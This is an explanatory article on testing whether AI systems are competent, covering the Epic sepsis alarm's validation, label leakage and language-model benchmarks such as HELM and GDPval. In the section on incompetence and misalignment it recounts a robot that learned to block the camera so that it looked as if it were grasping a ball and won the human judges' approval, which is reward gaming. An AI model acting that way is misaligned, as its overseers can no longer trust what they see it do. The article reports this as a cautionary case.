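# Testing whether AI systems are competent at important tasks, and the harm done when they are not

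## What competence and harm from incompetence mean

Competence testing in artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out whether a system does a given task well enough for the way people use it. Companies test systems before they sell them, researchers test them afterwards, and hospitals and government offices sometimes test them on their own records. Testing matters because a system can do harm by making mistakes, even when nobody means any harm. Michigan's automated system MIDAS had the legitimate job of detecting unemployment benefit fraud, but it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the accused, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy. The state cleared him two years later.

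### Basic terms

*Competence* means doing the intended task as well as a particular use requires, under the conditions of that use. The same translation app may be competent to translate restaurant menus but not surgical consent forms.

*Accuracy* is a narrower term for the share of test cases a system gets right under a stated scoring rule. A spam filter that sorts 970 of 1,000 test emails correctly is 97% accurate. That figure depends on the filter and also on which emails the tester picks and what the tester counts as spam.

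*Robustness* is how well a system's performance holds up when its inputs, tools or surroundings change. Raji and colleagues cite image-recognition models that had been tested by their developers on artificially distorted pictures but still faltered on real ones when the lighting or pose changed.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance. A system can be accurate but badly calibrated, and then its users cannot tell which answers to double-check.

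*Validity* is whether a test or tool measures what people say it measures. A written driving exam measures knowledge of the rules of the road, so a learner can pass it without being able to stop a car.

*External validation* is testing a system on data from a place or period its developer did not use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software caught 87% of cases in its validation study but 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the cameras there took poorer pictures.

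### Incompetence, misuse and misalignment

AI systems that work well also hurt people. Someone who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password, for example) needs the chatbot to write well. This is *misuse*, and the harm starts with the user's intention. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of harms and near misses that depends on press reports, and sorted the causes by intention. The intentional causes are systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems. The unintentional causes are errors by the AI, failures by the people overseeing it, and problems that arise from fitting a system into a particular setting.

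*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes incompetence from *misalignment*, which is harm from a wrong goal. The review covers the literature up to January 2023 and lists ten problems for the world to solve by 2050. The second is worst-case performance, or "the prevention of harm caused by incompetent systems". This includes robustness, and also calibration, because models at the time were consistently overconfident. The third is the alignment of *competent* systems, so that they act as their users intend.

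Their example of the alignment problem is a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball. Human judges watched through a fixed camera and rewarded whatever looked like a grasp. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to them and was easier. It had become good at winning approval, which is a different task from grasping.

One way to tell these kinds of harm apart is to imagine the system improving. A better chatbot writes more convincing phishing emails, so misuse gets worse. A more skilful robot whose goal is still approval will fake its grasps more cleverly. But a better fraud detector accuses fewer honest people, so the harm shrinks. *Harm from incompetence* is harm caused by a system doing its legitimate task badly, with no misuse and no wrong goal.

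These distinctions are not sharp. Leech and colleagues grant that one can treat alignment as a kind of robustness problem, since the system has to keep pursuing the goals it learned in training when it meets new situations. Hoffmann notes that intention comes in degrees and that many cases fall in between, where a developer or buyer was negligent. For example, a vendor that sells a medical tool without checking it is negligent but does not intend harm. If the tool fails, its failure is still incompetence in the sense above, and the vendor's negligence is a separate matter.

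### The ways systems fail

A system can be incompetent for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Raji and colleagues built the best-known classification from a public spreadsheet of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, compiled by journalism professionals. The researchers kept the 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, where the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They tagged each case with the element that had failed, then merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds until four groups remained.

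| Group | What it includes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that are impossible in concept; tasks that are impossible in practice | Software that claims to read "criminality" from a face, where appearance holds no such information |
| Engineering failures | Poor design; poor implementation; missing safety features | Idaho's formula for limits on disability assistance, whose makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
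| Post-deployment failures | Weak robustness; adversarial attacks; interactions nobody planned for | A Google search on what to do during a seizure, which returned advice on what *not* to do |
| Communication failures | False or overstated capabilities; products sold for the wrong purpose | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, which accountants mostly did by hand and which left some customers with books full of errors |

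The engineering group is the broadest. One of its cases began in 2014, when the BBC found students cheating on English exams that they needed for British visas, by sending other people to sit them. The exam company, ETS, used voice recognition on its recordings to look for stand-ins. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas anyway. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though only some of them did so by disproving the cheating. Raji and colleagues blame the system's design, because its makers put great effort into finding cheats and very little into protecting people it wrongly accused.

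The groups call for different responses. More testing can't fix software meant to judge criminality from faces, because no better version of it can exist. A tester could catch errors like the one in the seizure search by trying questions that contain "not." In a communication failure, the system may do something useful, but not what the buyer paid for.

The classification is a limited guide to risk. Its cases come from the press, so they can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often. It also counts attacks by adversaries as failures of function, whereas Hoffmann classes them as intentional harm. Hoffmann's approach better fits the definition of incompetence used here, although a system that is easy to fool was arguably already unfit for use.

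### Why accuracy does not settle harm

Knowing how a system can fail still leaves open how much harm to expect from one with a given test score. Part of the answer is plain probability. Writing P for the chance of something happening:

Serious harm per use = P(error) × P(serious, given an error) × P(not caught, given a serious error)

A less accurate system can do less harm, as two invented systems show. System A is 95% accurate, so it errs in 5% of uses. One in ten of its errors is serious, and people catch half of the serious ones. Its rate of serious harm is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of uses. System B is 92% accurate, so it errs in 8% of uses, but one in a hundred of its errors is serious, and people catch 80% of those. Its rate of serious harm is 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00016, or 0.016% of uses. At 10,000 uses a day, A does serious harm 25 times and B fewer than twice on average,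 so A's rate is about 16 times B's. To match B's rate by improving accuracy alone, A would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

An accuracy test measures only the first factor. The second, severity, depends on the task and on which errors the system tends to make, so a test that gives every mistake the same weight doesn't measure it. The third factor depends largely on the people and procedures around the system, so the same software can be safe in one office and dangerous in another.

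The factors also affect one another, which makes the formula harder to apply. Users may stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and so miss more of its rare errors. They may also start ignoring a system that is constantly wrong. Different kinds of error also need to be distinguished, because an alarm that stays silent when there is danger does a very different amount of harm from one that rings when there is none.

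### A hospital alarm: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which the organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment helps a great deal, but sepsis is hard to recognize early, so hospitals have good reason to want an automatic alarm. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for more than half of US hospitals, released one in 2018 called the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. The model uses data in a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates about every fifteen minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital has chosen.

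In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published what it described as the first independent validation. The team checked the model's scores on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, a base rate of just under 7% (the *base rate* is how common the thing one is looking for is among the cases examined). Michigan's hospital had set the threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table of hits and misses:

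| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The columns give two standard measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the alarm catches (843 of 2,552, or 33%). *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases, here stays without sepsis, in which the alarm does not go off (29,775 of 35,903, or 83%). The top row gives the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are right (843 of 6,971, or 12%). These percentages match those in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

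Only about one alert in eight is right, despite the alarm's specificity of 83%, mostly because the base rate of sepsis is low. Out of 1,000 stays, about 66 involve sepsis, and the alarm catches 22 of them. It also rings for 17% of the other 934, which makes 159 false alerts, so 22 of 181 alerts are right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about two in three alerts would be right if half of all patients had sepsis, and about one in fifty if 1% did. Therefore, nobody can apply one hospital's figure for how often the alerts are right to another hospital without knowing how common sepsis is at both.

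Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The model classified 30,618 of the 38,455 hospital stays correctly, which is 80%. An alarm that never rang would have missed every case of sepsis but still scored 93%, because most patients do not have sepsis.

Researchers therefore tend to compare such models by *AUC*, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

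Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed Epic's higher figures to its definitions, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, and hospitals bill differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but that it had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. This was a failure of validity, because the test measured agreement with doctors but hospitals treated it as a measure of early warning.

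Epic objected to the study, telling Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. Epic denied keeping the model secret, saying customers could see the full formula. The objection about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the sensitivity, which was already 33%, and it wouldn't change the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. The objection about tuning is stronger, because retraining a model on local patients can change how it ranks them.

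The harm from these misses depends on the third factor in the formula. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients the alarm missed got timely antibiotics anyway because staff had noticed the sepsis themselves. Neither the alarm nor the staff caught the other 680 or so in time. Most of them would presumably have waited as long without the alarm, so it would be unfair to blame the software for all 680 delays.

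The benefit was also small. The alarm identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff have limited attention, and if they had rechecked a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have made 109 checks for each case found. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

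### The answer in the data

Later work found a more basic flaw. Doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient meets its formal definition, and their orders for antibiotics or a blood culture appear in the record immediately. A model that takes the record as input can use those orders to predict sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the Epic model depended on them, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

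| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does slightly worse than chance. This problem is called *label leakage*, which means that the data the model predicts from already contains information about the answer. The leak was common, since staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the stays with sepsis. Some decline was inevitable because records contain less data early in a stay. But an alarm is useful only before anyone suspects sepsis, and this one had no predictive value in that period.

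(The 0.87 is easy to misread. Mirugwe writes that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. It is an AUC, and the share of septic patients found under that generous count was 79%.)

*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's reply that other organisations had studied the same model with different clinical workflows and published good results for patients. That is possible, since a hospital that responds well to a poor alarm may still gain from the extra attention. But the reply does not answer the finding about timing, which other researchers had also reached using a different method. Their 2023 comparison, covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, found that the model missed more cases and gave later warning than two older checklists. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends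 on hospital factors*, from University of Michigan IHPI, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis and cancer were more common and where more patients had several illnesses at once. These are the hospitals that would most want the help.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. The largest external test was not published until February 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

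The new version was better at every site and on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, agreed with what outsiders found. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. The base rate was only 2% to 7%, so even a much better model still produced many false alarms.

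The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very poor results. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan occurred in that period. The researchers left those cases out of the accuracy figures.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the locally trained version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. The same predictions had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three official definitions of sepsis. They also repeated the test for leakage. Under the definition Epic had used in training, using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not reduce the model's performance. Using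 only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The leakage is therefore much smaller than it was, but perhaps not gone. The model's scores also could not be read as probabilities, since a score of 60 out of 100 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

In June 2026, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues reported less favorable results from three hospitals around Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the revised model in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method counts each patient once, by their highest score, and gave an AUC of 0.86 with six false alerts for every true one. The other method evaluates the scores hour by hour, as staff see them, by checking whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours. It gave an AUC of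 0.62 with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The researchers argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the hours just before onset and discards earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The low figure may be partly because these hospitals had not retrained the model, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for single predictions over the same eight hours with a retrained one. But the lack of retraining cannot explain all of it, because the model did well on the per-patient count without being retrained.

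The two groups' findings also point to different ways for a hospital to handle the false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient. In their simulation, an eight-hour silence substantially reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hour-by-hour AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because an early false alarm had switched off the later true one. A hospital therefore has to choose between more false alarms and more missed true ones, and neither study's results can settle which is better.

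Epic told the healthcare reporter Anuja Vaidya that the four-system study had independently validated its current model, and that it too advises customers to validate and customise locally. That is a fair reading of the study's results on ranking patients, but Wong and colleagues did not design the study to test whether the alarm saves lives. It is possible for a sepsis alarm to do so. Mirugwe points to TREWS, a rival system from Johns Hopkins that was associated with fewer sepsis deaths in a study across several hospitals. Its makers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using Epic's revised model, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

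## Testing language models on professional work

A hospital can compare the single number the Epic alarm produces with what later happened to the patient. A *language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text, which people use as contracts, budgets and nursing reports. Later events often don't show whether a contract was well written, and two good lawyers would write the same contract differently. So testers have to decide what good work looks like before they can measure how often a model produces it.

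### How to build a test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that different models can take the same test. Suppose a letting agency wants to know whether a model can summarise leases. Building a benchmark for this takes five steps.

1. Choose the tasks. The agency might collect 200 leases, including the long and badly drafted ones that it gets in practice. Researchers often take a shortcut here. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than a quarter took at least some of their tasks from whatever data was easy to get.
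2. Write down what counts as a good answer. For a notice period this can be a *reference answer*, such as "two months". For a whole summary it is usually a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a grader can tick off.
3. Run the model. The agency has to fix the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason, because all of these affect the result. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note from OpenAI that its scores for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, are "the maximum at any effort". Someone who uses a different setting may get worse work.
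4. Score the answers. A program can compare short answers with the reference, and 81% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues do this for at least some tasks. Longer work needs human graders, or a second language model as judge.
5. Combine the scores into one figure. A test called GDP.pdf, on long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model that missed one criterion on every task would score about 92% if graders averaged the criteria. Under the test's actual rule, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calls the all-pass rate, it would score zero.

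The last choice should depend on the use. A lease summary that leaves out the tenant's right to end the lease early may be 92% complete, but a tenant who relies on it could lose a year's rent.

### HELM and its successors

In 2022 developers were testing their language models on very different sets of tasks, which made the results hard to compare. A Stanford group tried to fix this with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang et al., 2022), which tested 30 prominent models under the same conditions and reported seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Fairness meant that a model did as well when the text was in another dialect or mentioned another social group, while bias meant skewed portrayals of groups in the model's own writing. Most earlier benchmarks had focused on accuracy and left the other qualities to separate tests.

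To measure robustness, HELM made small changes to each input that should not affect the answer, such as typos or missing capital letters, and then counted the model's worst result across all versions of that input. Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right in the original form and in each of four altered forms. The first fails the same questions every time, so its worst-case score is still 90%. The second makes its errors at random, so it gets all five versions right for only 59% of questions (0.9 to the fifth power). An ordinary accuracy test gives both models 90%, although a typo could change the second model's answer.

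No single project has taken HELM's place. OpenAI's recent launch pages quote a composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which has moved from exam questions to simulated work. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that, for version 4.0, Artificial Analysis removed tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding, and added tests in which models must produce documents and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a late 2026 version that combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

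The tasks are more realistic than HELM's, but the range of metrics is narrower. None of the nine scoring rules uses a model's worst result across reworded versions of the same input. How often a model makes up facts counts for 5% of the total. Testers now check robustness mostly in agents, by repeating runs or breaking a tool on purpose.

### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work that people are paid to do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. They had an earlier model, GPT-4o, label every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as computer work if at least 60% of its tasks were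 digital, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and audio technicians, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (the average was 14), accepting fewer than one in ten applicants. These professionals wrote tasks based on their own past work, each consisting of a request, usually with files attached, and the finished product. One request, reproduced on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, is for a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing the position of every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Reviewers checked each task five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and each takes a professional about seven hours on average. The published results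 come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

To score a model, other professionals in the same occupation looked at the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used long dashes.

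The main figure is the *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work to be at least as good as the human's. Because ties count in the model's favor, equal quality can produce a rate above 50%. For example, if graders call 10% of comparisons ties and the model wins half of the rest, its rate is 55%.

The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had a rate of 47.6%, compared with about 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and less than 13% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and did steadily worse as tasks got longer.

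The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but did not supply it. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting problems, some of which were easy to fix. Its win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its pages as images before submitting them and gave it other advice on layout.

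### How bad the failures were

A win rate records only which piece of work a grader preferred, so an ugly slide and a wrong dose each count as one loss. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked a second group of experts to rate how bad each loss was in a sample of GPT-5's losses.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |
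| Bad | Unfit for use but not dangerous, such as an irrelevant or incoherent answer | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the human's work was better | about 48% |
| Model better | The second expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work | about 23% |

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so the 3% of losses is at most about 1.8% of all tasks.

The 3% figure is useful but rough. "Catastrophic" covers both insulting a customer and suggesting something that would injure someone, which is much worse. The second group rated only losses, so it could not find dangerous errors in work that had beaten the human's, and a polished report with one wrong number might well win. Professionals sometimes make catastrophic mistakes too, but the analysis doesn't measure how often, so we can't tell from the 3% whether replacing them with GPT-5 would make things worse.

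### From bad output to harm

Imagine a better model that loses 20% of its comparisons, with 3% of the losses still catastrophic. Over 10,000 tasks this gives:

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 60 catastrophic outputs

The 60 dangerous outputs account for only the first two factors in the earlier formula for serious harm, so nobody has been hurt yet. The number of harms depends on how many of the 60 get past review, and on how many of those someone then acts on with bad results. If a reviewer reads everything and catches 90% of the dangerous outputs, six get through, and if the reviewer catches half, 30 do. If the firm checks a random tenth of the work, even a perfect reviewer will find only about six and miss about 54. Counting all 60 as harms assumes that nobody checks the work and that every dangerous output does damage.

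Careful checking is expensive. The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks took 404 minutes on average to do one, and graders took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 outputs takes about 18,000 hours, or 300 hours for each catastrophic output. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work when it is not good enough:

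Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human's time

For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. GPT-5 by itself was 90 times as fast. With a win rate of 80%, the same formula gives about 194 minutes, and review takes up more than half of it. As models improve, review becomes the largest part of the time that remains, and firms have more reason to skip it. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches all inadequate work, and its makers acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

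### Scores in 2026

Win-or-tie rates rose quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI's announcements used a different measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, reports results on GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis. It uses the same 220 tasks, but AI judges compare the models' work with each other's, and each model gets an *Elo rating*, a system that comes from chess. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win this share of their comparisons, counting a tie as half:

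Expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

By November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order means little. The scale is fixed so that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 1,600, and at that distance the judges should prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

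Comparing the leader with a person is harder. In the June version of the scale, human experts' work stood at roughly 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points in July, which would mean it did better than the experts in about 94% of comparisons. OpenAI's own win-or-tie rate for it was lower, at 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962 points, which implies 45%, but OpenAI's rate for it was higher, at 67%. OpenAI's version uses different judges and lets models use different tools, so one kind of score can't be reliably converted into the other.

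Using an AI judge is far cheaper than paying for the 2,000 or more hours of expert time that the original method takes per model. Patwardhan and colleagues tried a judge that agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. But the judge, which was built on GPT-5, agreed with people less often about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. This fits earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges for GDPval-AA.

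These reports no longer break down failures by severity. Neither OpenAI's page for GPT-5.6 nor the GDPval-AA leaderboard does so, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page from September, has no GDPval result. A loss rate alone cannot show whether a model has become safer. GPT-5.5 loses 15% of its comparisons. If 3% of those losses are catastrophic, that is 45 dangerous outputs in 10,000 tasks, a quarter of GPT-5's maximum. But if training has mostly removed harmless mistakes and the catastrophic share has risen to 12%, the number is 180, about the same as GPT-5's maximum.

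Some newer tests do penalise serious errors. On AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office software, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. On a legal test called Harvey LAB-AA, one important made-up fact reduces the score for a task to zero. These rules improve on plain averages because a model can't make up for a dangerous error with good work elsewhere in the same task. Still, a zero for inventing a fact counts the same as a zero for leaving the work unfinished, so the headline score doesn't show how often a model makes dangerous errors.

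### Averages hide the failures

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argue that a single average prevents people from predicting how a system will do in their own situation. They cite breast cancer screening software that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed some cancers that all six had found. The developers could not easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the average would have no reason to look for these cases.

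Burnell and colleagues want researchers to break results down by the features that affect performance and publish the result for every test item so that others can do their own analysis. They cite a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. HELM was one of the exceptions.

There are good reasons to report an average. It allows quick comparison, labelling every item for a breakdown takes a lot of work, and if the data are split into enough small groups, some will look bad by chance. GDPval has this last problem because its result for each occupation rests on just five tasks, so a low score for nurses may reflect one awkward request. Even all 220 tasks are too few to find rare catastrophic outputs reliably. A model that produces 60 of them in 10,000 tasks has about a one in four chance of producing none in a single run through the 220. Breakdowns are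 worth having, but finding the worst failures requires far more tasks or a deliberate search for them.

### Faulty answer keys

Models are sometimes marked wrong because the test itself contains an error. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for errors in 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got "wrong". They corrected false answers and threw out questions that were ambiguous or made no sense. In one, a person has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags the person has, but the answer key had 2.

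| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 |

These results show that the models were better than their scores suggested, but the remaining errors were real, and the questions were easy. One question used a sentence saying that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" was, most of the models chose the pen rather than the coffee. One version of Claude correctly worked out that 4,422 pupils need exactly 737 six-seat buses and then rounded up to 738.

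Vendrow and colleagues criticize how researchers retire benchmarks. Once models score about 95%, people assume that errors in the answer key account for the remaining 5% and move on to harder questions. So nobody finds out whether models ever get the easy questions right every time, as users who rely on them need.

The models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, so these mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. The stronger models also made fewer of them, which suggests that models become somewhat more reliable as they get better at hard questions. But answer keys are still a problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped using a leading coding test after finding two major issues with it, even though it had created that version to fix an earlier one.

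GDPval relies on graders' opinions rather than an answer key, and those opinions are also noisy. When a second expert reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work nearly a quarter of the time.

### Does the score measure the job?

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its answer key has no errors. In their review, Bean and colleagues asked 29 experts to check what each of the 445 benchmarks claimed to measure and how. They found that 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In one of their examples, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle more difficult numbers.

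The review is better evidence of weak reporting than of weak tests, since a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The papers it covers date from 2018 to 2024, before GDPval and the other tests of office work.

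GDPval does better than most such tests. Its tasks come from real jobs, it has a human baseline, and experts rated how representative the 220 tasks were at 4.5 out of 5. Even so, they cover only 14% of the tasks that the Department of Labor lists for these occupations. Presentation may also account for part of the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files make up over 80% of the products, and that Claude Opus 4.1 was far behind people on plain text. Layout is arguably part of professional work, and clients care about it. But a neat layout can also make mistakes harder to see, which is a problem if it also leads graders to prefer the work.

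### Missing context and follow-up

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one message, and the model answers once. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, ask a colleague where the figures are, and revise a draft after comments. Patwardhan and colleagues list this difference as a limitation. They also exclude tasks that depend on confidential personal data, special software or conversations with others.

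They also measured some of the effect by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Graders thought that 89% of the original requests were about as clear as real ones, which suggests that the instructions are not unusually detailed. However, the test still gives no chance to ask questions about a request.

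Newer tests supply more context. Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Briefcase, with 91 tasks from four simulated business projects that each last several weeks. The model has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, spreadsheets and chat logs, and can take up to 500 steps. However, it does each task separately, without its own earlier work. It also cannot talk to the user, so if information is missing, it has to make an assumption and write it down. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertises that the model asks questions when the answer could change the result. Asking such questions could prevent a good deal of harm, but a model gets no credit for it on AA-Briefcase.

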